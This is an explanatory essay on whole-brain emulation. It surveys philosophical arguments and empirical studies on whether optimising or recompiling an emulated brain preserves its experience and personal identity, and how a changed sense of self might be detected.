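In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a machine called Olympia to ask whether idle parts can affect experience. He starts with a computer whose run is assumed to produce some experience, and records everything it does. Olympia merely steps through the recorded changes in order, using troughs of water as its memory. It would respond wrongly to any other input, so it isn't running the original program. Maudlin then attaches spare copies of the original computer, each ready to take over if the input departs from the recording. The whole assembly would respond correctly to any input, so it does run the program, even though the input never departs from the recording and the spares never move.

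If running the right program is enough for experience, attaching the spares switches experience on and jamming them switches it off, yet the physical activity during the run is the same either way. Maudlin concluded that it is inconsistent to hold both that experience depends only on a system's physical activity and that running the right program is enough to produce it.

Engineers could create a practical version of the puzzle by deleting code. Suppose they record an emulated woman listening to a concert for an hour, then rerun that hour without the neurons that never fired. She would respond to the music exactly as before, but if somebody called her name during the rerun, she might not hear it.

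One response is to accept that a system's consciousness depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. Mark Bishop, a British computer scientist, objected in 2002 with his own fading argument. He argued that, on this view, the woman's experience must fade or vanish if engineers delete the idle parts one at a time, even though her brain's activity never changes. Chalmers can reply that each deletion changes the organisation, whereas his own argument holds it fixed. That answers the objection, but it implies that a neuron that stays silent all evening can affect how the music sounds.

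Kanai and Ma would count only the parts that help to produce the current state, which excludes Maudlin's spares. This rule can give odd results for emulations, because the same silent neuron could count in a time-driven program, which keeps rewriting its voltage, but not in an event-driven one. The difference would be small for a large cortical neuron, which receives spikes almost constantly, but could be large in the fly model, where most of the brain is quiet.

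### Merging identical runs

An emulation with repeatable arithmetic and identical inputs does the same thing every time. A data centre that received two requests for the same run could therefore compute it once and send the result to both customers. If the woman has a headache during the run, and two separate runs would have contained two headaches, then computing it only once prevents one of them.

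Nick Bostrom argued in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences. One of his reasons is ethical. The universe may be so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere. If identical experiences counted as one, nobody could cause or prevent any suffering, because all of it would exist anyway. Kanai and Ma also count two runs as two instances, just as two people with similar brains are still two people. On this view, merging the runs halves the amount of experience without changing its quality.

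Counting runs can be difficult because some computers that must not fail do every calculation on several processors at once and compare the answers. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss treats two systems as equivalent if their components and states match one to one. He imagines an exact copy of a person. The original and the copy each have the right organisation, but so does the combined system whose components are matching pairs, one from each. Functionalists seem to have to count three minds, or perhaps one, where there are obviously two. Pruss takes this as a reason to reject standard functionalism, though a functionalist could add a rule against counting overlapping systems.

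Bostrom allowed that machines with unreliable components or partly doubled circuits could have an amount of experience between that of one mind and that of two. If experience can vary in amount like this, the fading argument leaves out the possibility that the person halfway through the replacements has less experience but not duller experience, and is right to call the uniforms bright red.

### Integrated information theory

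Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, makes physical causal structure decisive. It measures how much a system, taken as a whole, determines its own past and future states beyond what its parts determine separately. The calculation for the future, in the theory's current version, is

$$\varphi = \min_{\theta}\; p \,\log_2 \frac{p}{p_\theta}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the intact system enters a particular next state, and *p*_θ is the same probability after a cut θ replaces the signals between two parts with random noise. The cut that makes the least difference determines the value. A similar calculation is done for the previous state, and the smaller of the two results is used.

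The two-bit circuit consists of two memory elements wired to each other, with the input held fixed. The intact circuit enters its next state with certainty, so *p* is 1. If a cut randomises the signal from *y* to *x*, the next *x* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *p*_θ is one half and φ is 1 bit. Cutting the signal from *x* to *y* gives the same φ.

The same rule can run on a computer with a stored program. Its memory holds the next *x* and *y* for each of the eight combinations, 16 bits in all. A clock steps the machine through reading the current state, selecting the right entry and writing the result back. The clock drives the rest of the machine and the program affects the results, but no signals travel back to either. A cut that blocks signals in that direction therefore removes nothing, so *p*_θ equals *p*, the logarithm is zero, and φ for the whole computer is zero. Only small parts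 with internal loops have any φ.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more general version of this example, in which a basic stored-program computer perfectly simulates another small system. By the theory's measure, the two systems do not have the same experience. This is true whatever the computer simulates, because a new program changes the contents of memory but not the wiring. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly neuron by neuron, without having our experience.

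But the theory does not require biology. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious. A machine with physical neuron circuits, such as BrainScaleS, comes much closer to that structure than a graphics processor that works through thousands of neurons in turn. Under the theory, moving an emulation from such a machine to a graphics processor could therefore end its experience without changing what it says.

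The dancing argument relies on this situation being absurd, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses versions of gradual replacement to criticise the theory's conclusion about simulated brains. Supporters of the theory accept the consequence. They hold that consciousness depends on what a system is, while reports, including reports about experience, are things it does.

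Kanai and Ma argue that analysing a computer transistor by transistor assumes that the hardware elements are the right units, when the computer's own dynamics might divide it up differently. They also question the theory's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, a simulated brain might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever is true of the transistors.

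### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support a theory of this kind. Any network with loops has a loop-free equivalent that gives the same outputs. To unfold the two-bit circuit, an engineer builds a new *x* and *y* for every step, each computed once from the previous pair. Later parts never affect earlier ones, so φ is zero. But researchers find out whether people are conscious of something by asking them or watching what they do. This evidence would be the same for the circuit and its unfolded version, yet the theory assigns experience only to the original. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories based on causal structure are either false or beyond scientific testing.

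Nobody would unfold a whole emulation to save time, because one hour in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would need 36 million copies of every neuron. But many programs use a milder form of unfolding. They write each new state into a different area of memory from the old one, so no single piece of hardware holds *y* throughout.

Supporters of integrated information theory reply that everyone starts from their own experience. They work out which features of the brain could account for it, then apply the result to other systems. On this view, behaviour alone can't settle whether an emulation has the same experience.

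Kanai and Ma accept that no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two circuits, but point out that intervening inside them can. Clamping *y* means holding one component fixed in the looped circuit, but a different component at each step in the unfolded one. They leave open whether this difference matters to experience.

The unfolding argument counts as much against Chalmers's principle as against its original target, since a lookup table can give the same reports as a brain despite being organised differently. Anyone who thinks inner workings matter to experience has to rely partly on evidence other than behaviour. So no interview could show whether two compiled versions of an emulation with matching outputs differ in experience.

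### Whether a program's parts are real enough

Someone can accept functionalism and still doubt that ordinary computers implement the right organisation in the right way. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, lists ways in which the parts of a program may lack integrity, meaning an existence reasonably independent of the program's description:

- Neurons act on each other directly, whereas numbers in memory sit still until a processor changes them.
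- A neuron is made of much the same material from one moment to the next, but a program may store the same variable in different places.
- A scheduler may decide which processor will handle the next stage of a calculation only when that stage is due.
- Compressed formats can store similar states as quite different patterns of bits.

These doubts apply to optimisations that don't change a program's results. In the Loihi 2 fly model, for example, many synapses share a single strength stored in one piece of memory. Shiller discusses a possible rule against such overlap between parts. The doubts also apply to flexible scheduling, which speeds up a program by not fixing in advance where each part will run.

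Shiller offers a thought experiment to support requirements like these. A machine takes in a frozen brain, calculates its next state, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from fresh atoms. Each new brain becomes the next input, so the series passes through all the states of a living brain. Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious. An emulation that reads one block of memory and writes the next does something similar.

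Chalmers draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. He imagines replacing every neuron with a tiny person who follows the neuron's rule. The tiny people then take over one another's neurons, keeping written notes on the ones they have taken over, until one worker does everything. If the notes and what the worker does to them preserve the organisation, the fading argument applies at each stage, and the final system is conscious. The experience belongs to the system, not to the worker. A single processor that simulates thousands of neurons has the same role as the worker.

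Shiller claims little certainty for any one requirement, and notes that some versions might also exclude human brains. But if several are plausible, engineers have a reason to prefer hardware that gives each neuron its own fixed place, even when shared hardware would produce the same results.

### Does experience need a living brain?

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. He produces good answers without understanding any of them. Searle also compared simulating a mind to simulating a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. He concluded that following a program cannot be enough for understanding, and that minds depend on the causal powers of brains.

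The comparison with a simulated storm is circular. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, and functionalists think experience is more like adding. Kanai and Ma agree that the man in Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and that following rules alone is not enough. But they think that if the whole room had the inner organisation of a Chinese speaker, Searle would have to say what was still missing.

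In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. Kanai and Ma's candidates for what an emulation might lack include metabolism, cell membranes, neurotransmitters, glia and the body's constant work of keeping itself alive. An emulation could model some of these, and it could include hormones, a virtual heartbeat and energy supplies that run down. But if consciousness requires a real body at risk of falling apart, a simulated body would not help, however detailed.

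Block, who also holds that biology matters, pointed out in 2022 that every system we are sure is sentient processes information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He made his case again in "Can only meat machines be conscious?" (2025). Pelczar contrasts Block's position with a weaker one, that only living tissue can perform certain functions that consciousness needs. An emulation that performed all the functions would count against the weaker position but not against Block's, because he thinks that biology contributes something besides function.

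All the creatures we are sure are conscious use electrical and chemical signals, but this does not show that the signals are necessary. Those creatures also have cells, ancestors and a metabolism, and we cannot tell from this which of these features matter. Functionalists can add the fading argument, which is awkward for Block in particular. If chemical signalling is essential, replacing a person's synapses one at a time with electronic equivalents should dim the person's experience while they insist that nothing has changed. Block can accept that result, as supporters of integrated information theory do.

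If a biological view is right, an emulation on a computer has no experience, so optimising it cannot take any away. In the table, "none" means no experience before or after the change.

| Change to the emulation | Inputs and outputs are enough (Pelczar) | Organisation is enough (Chalmers) | Organisation in stable, separate parts (Shiller's requirements) | Integrated information theory | Biology is necessary |
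|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another conventional computer, exact arithmetic | Same | Same | Possibly none | None | None |
| Shared storage and flexible scheduling, identical results | Same | Same | More doubtful than before | None | None |
| Move from shared processors to one physical circuit per neuron | Same | Same | More likely to be conscious | Experience could begin | None |
| Rounded or pruned synapses | Similar if dispositions are similar | Probably similar for small changes, with no guarantee | Similar, with the same doubts | None on conventional computers | None |
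| Neural network in place of each neuron | Same if it is accurate for every input | Same if accurate and neurons are the smallest parts that matter | Doubtful if neurons share one network | None on conventional computers | None |
| Deleting parts that stay idle in one run | May change, because dispositions are lost | Not guaranteed, because the organisation changes | May change | None on conventional computers | None |
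| Whole brain replaced by a lookup table | Same | Not guaranteed | Probably none | None | None |
| Two identical runs merged into one | Same quality, disputed amount | Same quality, disputed amount | Same quality, disputed amount | None | None |

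## Whether the emulation is still the same person

An emulation could have exactly the experiences the original person would have had and still be someone else. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, illustrates this with a man who has a molecule-for-molecule identical twin. The two have the same organisation and the same kind of experience, but killing the man would still end his life, even if his twin survived. So preserving a person's organisation is not enough to preserve the person.

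This question arises both when the woman's brain is scanned and when the resulting program is recompiled. Scanning turns her brain into a program and destroys the brain. Years may pass between her last living thought and the program's first. Recompiling turns that program into another, perhaps many times. On some theories of personal identity, she could survive one of these changes but not the other.

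Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, as quoted by the blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009), distinguishes between producing activity characteristic of a particular brain and continuing the original mind. It treats the second as a higher level of success, whether the emulation is the very same person or only what the roadmap calls a "surviving continuer".

### Memory, character and the right kind of cause

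In the seventeenth century John Locke tied personal identity to memory. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the example of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, who remembers the flogging and captures an enemy flag. The officer becomes an old general, who remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If memory determines identity, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy, which is impossible.

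Later psychological theories use chains of memory instead. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit counts the direct links between a person on two different days, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or carrying out an intention. The person on one day is strongly connected to the person on another if they share at least half as many links as nearly everybody has from one day to the next. On this view, the general is the same person as the boy because a chain of these strong connections joins them.

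Supporters disagree about what must cause the links. On the narrow view, the cause must be the normal one, which for a human is the continued existence of the brain. The wide view allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all. If a scan missed a memory and a software bug happened to restore it, only the widest view would count that memory as a link. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber calls the narrow view arguably the standard one.

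On the narrow view, the woman dies when the scan destroys her brain, even if every memory carries over. Recompiling is harder to judge, because an emulation normally carries a memory forward by reading a stored state and computing the next one, and a faithful translation also starts by reading the stored state. Someone could therefore say that scanning kills the woman and creates a new person who survives every software update.

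Parfit thought that such disputes matter less than they seem to. Suppose surgeons move each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories. They are two people, so they cannot both be her. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that she had survived, and the other half's survival would hardly mean that she had died. Parfit concluded that the psychological relation she has to both patients, which he called Relation R, is what matters, not identity. He also thought that Relation R matters whatever its cause, so an accurate scan would be about as good for her as ordinary survival.

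### Chalmers's arguments for and against survival

Chalmers sets out an argument on each side, using a man called Dave. The argument against survival begins with an upload that leaves the brain unharmed:

1. Engineers scan Dave without damage and start the program. BioDave still has the old body, and DigiDave is in the computer. DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
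3. So Dave does not survive a destructive upload.

Step 1 is plausible because BioDave seems entitled to keep Dave's house and friends. Closest-continuer theorists reject step 2. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. But then whether Dave is alive in the computer depends on what happened to a brain somewhere else. Another reply is to treat the case like Parfit's divided brain and say that Dave survives as both.

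The argument for survival begins with a gradual upload:

1. Each month for 100 months, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Each month's patient is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If that is true every month, the patient at the end is Dave.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.
4. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading, in which the whole brain changes at once.
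5. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

Anyone who denies step 1 has to say that a small replacement can kill a person. Since the surgeons could replace as little as one neuron at a time, the ordinary death of a neuron might then be fatal too. Chalmers adds that if Dave is awake throughout, his stream of consciousness probably continues from beginning to end, which is strong evidence that he remains the same person. That supports step 3 but does little to support step 4, because an instant replacement has no intermediate stages during which his consciousness could continue.

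A ship seems to remain the same ship if sailors replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new ship. A critic can therefore accept gradual uploading and reject step 4. Chalmers considers this the best reply for pessimists, and the divided-brain reply the best for optimists. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload.

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were similarly divided over whether someone survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% among those who favoured a biological theory.

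The argument against survival is weaker for recompiling an emulation. BioDave has a natural claim to be Dave because he has Dave's body. If engineers start the old and new versions of an emulation from the same snapshot on two new machines, neither has a similar claim, so there is little reason to call the new one the copy.

### The animal that stays behind

Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* defends animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. An organism can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, because the message contains no part of the dog. Scanning a brain also moves only information, so on this view the scanned person stays behind as slices of preserved tissue, and the program is someone else.

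Olson illustrates the problem with a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. A British society wants to question a replica, to spare the real man the ordeal, while an Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. Both would do the same thing with the scan, so if uploading moved people into computers, there would be no difference between reviving him and making a copy.

Olson also tests Parfit's claim about what matters. He imagines kidnappers who will scan him harmlessly, start the program, and torture either him or the program, whichever he chooses. He would much rather they tortured the program, which suggests that uploading does not preserve what matters to him. Most people would probably choose the same way. But he admits that his reactions might be mistaken, and his example leaves the original body alive, whereas someone whose brain the scan will destroy has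 no surviving body to favour.

Animalism doesn't directly settle whether a person survives recompiling, since the emulated person was never an animal. If an animalist accepts that a computer can think, the most natural view is that the computer itself is the thinker. An update on the same machine would then alter the thinker's mind, as learning alters an animal's, while moving the program to another machine would create a new thinker. Oddly, engineers could also delete the woman's program and load a stranger's, and the thinker would survive with none of her memories.

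Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, rejects uploading on similar grounds. He argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in one particular physical system, which no copy can continue. If the upload is not conscious, its survival has no value to the person, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to the upload rather than to them. The same reasoning would count against moving an emulation to a new machine.

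### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Many people would accept a gradual upload but refuse a scan. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that this is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures end with the same artificial brain, identical to the last atom, and compare each with an instant replacement, in which tiny devices beside every neuron all take over when someone flips a switch.

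Scanning moves each neuron's function farther than instant replacement does. But in instant replacement, each device still sits 10 to 100 micrometres from the centre of the neuron it replaces, which adds up to 860 to 8,600 kilometres over 86 billion neurons. If distance mattered, the patient would either die beyond some cut-off or become gradually less themselves as the distance grew. Both are hard to believe when the resulting brain is the same in every case.

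Gradual and instant replacement differ in speed, and the same objection applies to any cut-off speed between them. Even a replacement lasting 100 days would have to convert about 10,000 neurons a second. Wiley and Koene conclude that the patient survives either all three procedures or none, and they favour survival.

Weber replies that speed does matter for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's parts over several years, the owner still has the same car, but if it replaces them all overnight, the owner has a new one. Weber argues that this is because an object persists only if its own earlier state largely causes its later state, and new parts need time to become part of the object.

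In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a replacement counts as an old part after three units of time. Old parts make up 97% of the object at any moment if one part is replaced per unit of time, 85% if five are, and 70% if ten are. If all the parts change at once, the share is zero. Weber accepts that some speeds of replacement will be borderline cases, just as there are borderline heaps of sand.

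Favouring gradual replacement is therefore not simply a mistake, but this argument will persuade only people who think a person needs a continuing physical object. On the wide view of cause, it does not matter whether the parts are old or new.

Weber's distinction is useful when recompiling an emulation for new chips. Nobody can scan dead tissue gradually in his sense, but engineers could move a running emulation 1% at a time, letting each group of neurons work with the rest before moving the next. This would take little extra work and might satisfy someone who considers an instant switch fatal.

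### A person is not a program

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, object to the idea that a mind is software. They argue that a program is a list of instructions, as abstract as an equation, and does not exist in space or time. People act on the world, and time passes for them, so a person cannot be a program. Schneider accepted in an interview by Naff, in *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, that the brain might run a program, but said this would not make her the program.

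Recompiling makes the software view harder to defend. If the woman were a list of instructions, any compiler that produced a different list would replace her with someone else, even if the new program did the same thing. If she survives recompiling, she must be something more general, such as a pattern of causes and effects that different programs can share.

Olson also objects to the view that a person is a pattern. A pattern can be in several places at once, like the text of *Moby-Dick*, so on this view two running copies would be one person in two places. But a pattern cannot change, and people do, for instance when they fall asleep. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013) reports a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, that *Ulysses* is the same book in every copy, but two readers absorbed in it are still two people.

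Some philosophers apply to people the distinction between a type, such as a novel, and its tokens, the individual copies. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading loses the token and keeps the type, and *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses the distinction to allow one person to branch into several. But Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract, like types, while the leading theories of personal identity treat them as concrete.

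In 2015 Michael Cerullo proposed a theory of branching identity, in which a person's consciousness continues wherever their psychological structure does, even in two places at once. Wiley and Koene recommend it, and Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* applies it to someone who is awake while the program starts. The two resulting people would have equal claims to the original's past. But they would be different people from each other, so "same person" cannot have its ordinary meaning here. The theory then seems to add little to Parfit's claim that the original is related to both in the way that matters for survival.

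### Traits that a wiring diagram would miss

These arguments mostly assume an accurate emulation. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome could provide one, because it leaves out neuromodulators and hormones. Drugs that act on these can quickly make someone calm or excited without changing the wiring. An emulation built from wiring alone might therefore keep a person's memories but lose traits that people often see in themselves, such as energy or patience.

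The economist Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on Overcoming Bias that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims are true but long known, and that the third is false. Mandelbaum's objection does not apply to an emulation that models the missing chemistry correctly. But if the first emulation gets the person's temperament wrong, scanning may fail to preserve the person even on a psychological theory of identity. Every faithful recompilation would then preserve the wrong temperament.

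### Deleting the old version before the new one starts

Suppose engineers stop the woman's program at midnight, save its complete state, translate it without loss for new chips, delete the old program, and start the new one at one o'clock.

Parfit and supporters of the wide view have no reason to object, because every memory, belief and intention carries over through a reliable process, and the hour's pause does not change the stored state.

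Someone who thinks a person survives only if the same machine continues could say that the emulated person ended at midnight, or that she would have survived on the old chips. They also have to decide whether she survives when an operating system moves part of her to different memory while she runs. If they say she survives a small move but not a complete one, they face the same borderline cases as Weber.

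Backups cause trouble for theories on which a person survives only if she never branches. Suppose the engineers keep the midnight snapshot and somebody starts it ten years later. Two people now continue the woman who existed at midnight, so on a strict version of the rule neither is her. The person who has lived on the new chips for those ten years was therefore wrong all along to think she was the same woman, because of something that had not yet happened.

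### Running both versions for a minute

Engineers might prefer to test the new version before deleting the old one. Suppose they run both for a minute and then delete the old version.

If no one can survive branching, the woman ceases to exist when the new version starts. Two new people replace her, and one of them dies a minute later, when the old version is deleted. She would have survived if the new version had started after the deletion. Olson considers this kind of rule arbitrary, because the second program has no effect on the first. Closest-continuer theorists would probably say that the old version is her if it has stayed on the same machine, so deleting it either kills her or makes the new version her.

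Another option is to count two people from the start. On the temporal-parts view, which Olson also discusses, a person is a series of stages in time, and two people can share their early stages as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. Two people would then have shared the emulation for years before the update, and one of them would die after the minute-long test.

Parfit discussed a similar case, in which someone lives on briefly after a machine has made a replica of them. He compared it to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half-hour before sleep. People who take such a pill do not think they are about to die, although nobody will remember that half-hour.

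How much is lost by deleting the old version depends on what happens during the minute. If the old version talks to her sister while the new one looks at a test pattern, her memory of the conversation is lost. If both receive identical input and their arithmetic matches exactly, the new version has all the same memories, and on Parfit's account nothing that matters is missing. Engineers who run both versions should therefore give them the same input.

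### A thousand small edits

Lossy edits raise a different problem, because each one can be harmless and the total can still be large. Suppose each edit destroys 0.1% of the remaining psychological links between the woman and her life before the editing. After a thousand edits, the proportion left is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Each version is strongly connected to the next, so the woman survives on a theory that counts chains of strong connections. She survives even though fewer than half of the direct links to the first version remain after 693 edits. If engineers made all the changes at once, only 37% of the links would remain, too few for strong connection. On the same theory she would then not survive, although the final program would be the same.

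The result also depends on whether the intermediate versions ever run. A compiler could make a thousand changes to a stored file in an hour, and nobody would have lived through any of the stages. It is unclear whether a version that never runs can be a link in the chain between the original person and the final version. Engineers could run each version for a minute to satisfy the theory, but it is hard to believe that those minutes would determine whether the person survives.

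Parfit designed his spectrum arguments for cases like this. In the psychological spectrum, a surgeon replaces a person's memories and traits with somebody else's, a few at a time. In the physical spectrum, the surgeon replaces the cells with exact duplicates, and the mind stays the same. The combined spectrum changes both. The person at its far end has the body and mind of the film star Greta Garbo, and nothing of the original person.

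Nobody could plausibly claim that the original person survives to the end of the combined spectrum. A sharp boundary is also hard to believe, because a difference of a few cells and a few memories would then determine whether the person survived. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "Is it the same person?" is empty, because once we know which links remain and what caused them, there is nothing more to find out.

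Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading does not show that a person would survive a series of small, lossy edits. If every small enough edit preserved the person, a long enough series would turn her into a stranger and she would still be herself. His argument avoids this problem because each silicon circuit does exactly what the neurons it replaces did. Wiley and Koene similarly note that a heap of sand plainly differs from a single grain, whereas all their procedures produce the same brain. A series of lossy edits ends with a different mind, so neither defence applies.

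The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If each edit makes the neurons involved in fear 0.02% easier to excite, a thousand edits make them 22% easier to excite, although each change would be too small to distinguish from noise. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, the typical total change would be only about 0.6%.

Engineers could avoid much of this drift by keeping one full-precision master copy and compiling every fast version from it. But the woman keeps learning in the fast version, so they would have to translate her new memories back into the master, which could also introduce errors.

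### Compared with ordinary change

The table gives each theory's verdict on the cases above. The scan destroys the brain, and recompiling is lossless except in the last column.

| Theory | Scanning the brain | Old version deleted first | Both run for a minute | A thousand small lossy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause, no branching | Survives | Survives | Ends when the second version starts | Survives if the chain holds |
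| Psychological continuity that needs the normal cause | Dies, and a new person begins | New person survives if reading a stored state is normal | Same branching problem | Same condition |
| Parfit's Relation R | About as good as survival | As good as survival | At worst, loses a minute | Gradually loses what matters |
| Closest continuer | Survives | Survives | Old version probably has the better claim | Survives if each version is close enough |
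| Animalism | Dies | No direct verdict | No direct verdict | No direct verdict |
| Continuing mental hardware (Weber) | Dies | May survive on the same machine | Probably the version on the old machine | May survive on the same machine |
| Person as a pattern | Survives | Survives if the pattern includes only what both versions share | One person in two places | Does not strictly survive, since the pattern changes |
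| Branching identity | Survives | Survives | Survives as both | Survives if the structure is continuous |

Turner and Schneider list two other positions. In the first, a person is an immaterial soul, so the emulation is the same person only if the soul follows the program, which no engineer can check. In the second, the self is an illusion, so strictly speaking nobody survives a scan, an update or a night's sleep.

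If psychological links are what matter, a lossless update is no worse than an ordinary night's sleep, and perhaps slightly better, since a sleeping brain forgets things and a stored program does not. On Parfit's view, the minute-long test is no worse than mild amnesia, but on a theory that rules out branching it is fatal. For people who think survival requires a continuing body or brain, scanning has no everyday equivalent, because no living person loses all their matter at once. Gradual replacement resembles the slow exchange of matter in our brains, and Chalmers points out that if that exchange is not killing us, it is unclear why slowly exchanging neurons for circuits would.

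A thousand edits could resemble decades of ageing. Someone who lost 2.5% of their remaining links to their youth every year would have about 36% left after forty years, and hardly anyone would say that they had died. On Parfit's account, the edited woman is about as closely related to her earlier self as an old woman is to herself at thirty. But the old woman lived for forty years while she lost those links, and she formed new memories in each of them. If the engineers make their edits in an afternoon, the emulated woman loses as much without gaining those years or memories.

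## How a changed sense of self could be detected

Philosophers may never agree on whether an emulated woman is the person whose brain engineers scanned, but her sense of identity is easier to study because brain injuries sometimes alter it in living people. It includes her memories of events in her life, her knowledge of her own character (for instance, that she is shy), moral traits such as honesty that her family would recognise, and the feeling that her memories, thoughts and body belong to her. An injury can remove one of these and leave the others, so a test of her memory alone could miss a change in the rest.

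### Which changes make someone seem different

In *The essential moral self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols compared these ingredients in five online studies of Americans. In one, 148 people each read one version of a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident and either recovers fully or loses one ability. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral.

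| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience moved the average past neutral. In another study, 209 people estimated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. They put the change at 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality, and about 40% for desires, memories and perception. Estimates for memories ranged from 22% for time spent commuting to 53% for cherished times with parents and 66% for traumatic events.

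The other studies involved a soul that moves into a new body, a reincarnated person, and a friend seen again after 40 years. Moral traits ranked highest every time. According to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, a page in a database of replication attempts, Feldman and Wong successfully repeated the work in 2025.

The participants may have been using "the same person" loosely, as people do when they say that a friend has been a different person since the divorce. The results are better evidence of which changes other people see as deep than of whether a person survives them.

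Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then surveyed 248 people who were close to real patients, mostly their wives and husbands. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of the muscles. All three groups were about equally impaired in daily life. Respondents rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS.

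Across all the patients, moral change was by far the best predictor of seeming like a different person. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Language loss had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

That last result is less certain than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, and an estimate that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if memory did not matter. With only 114 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a wife who felt abandoned might have rated her husband lower on both.

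If relatives judge emulations the same way, they would readily notice an update that made the woman cruel but often miss one that erased her memories of her twenties.

### Memories that feel like someone else's

People can lose nearly all their personal memories and still know what they are like. *Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had been starved of oxygen. Afterwards he could not recall anything he had ever done, or the year he was born. Yet when researchers asked him twice which personality traits described him, his answers were consistent and matched how other people saw him. He could not do the same for his daughter's traits.

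A person can also keep accurate memories but lose the sense that they are his own. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes an engineer, R.B., who was hit by a car while cycling. Afterwards he could recall at will scenes from his childhood and his student days at MIT, and other people confirmed that the memories were accurate, but they did not feel like his. He compared one, of a family trip to the beach, to a photo of somebody else's holiday. He was not sad about being unable to walk, because he did not feel that he was the person who used to walk. The feeling of ownership came back one memory at a time over about eight months.

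Klein and Nichols conclude that the sense of identity has two parts, the content of a memory and a feeling of "mineness" that normally comes with it. In *Memory and mineness in personal identity*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache disputes their account of R.B.'s case, and Klein defends it in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (2016). One patient's descriptions are not enough to show how memory works in general. But R.B. would have passed any quiz about his past, so a test of an emulation should also check whether its memories feel like its own.

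In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their thoughts, body or actions, although they know that nothing has really changed. In *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions in Individuals With Depersonalization* (2024), Fino, Jemmett‐Skinner and colleagues put the prevalence of the lasting disorder at about 1%. They interviewed 19 people, many of whom described living in a dream or feeling like a robot. One felt as if they were "speaking on behalf of someone else" when meeting new people.

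Brief episodes are much more common. *Obsessive-compulsive symptoms and dissociative experiences* cites estimates that between 26% and 74% of people have one at some point. An emulated woman who felt unreal the day after an update might be having an ordinary episode. Several interviewees found that dwelling on the feeling made it worse, so engineers who asked her every hour whether she still felt like herself might cause the feeling they were checking for. For comparison, they would have to question the version from before the update just as often, and tell neither version which one it was.

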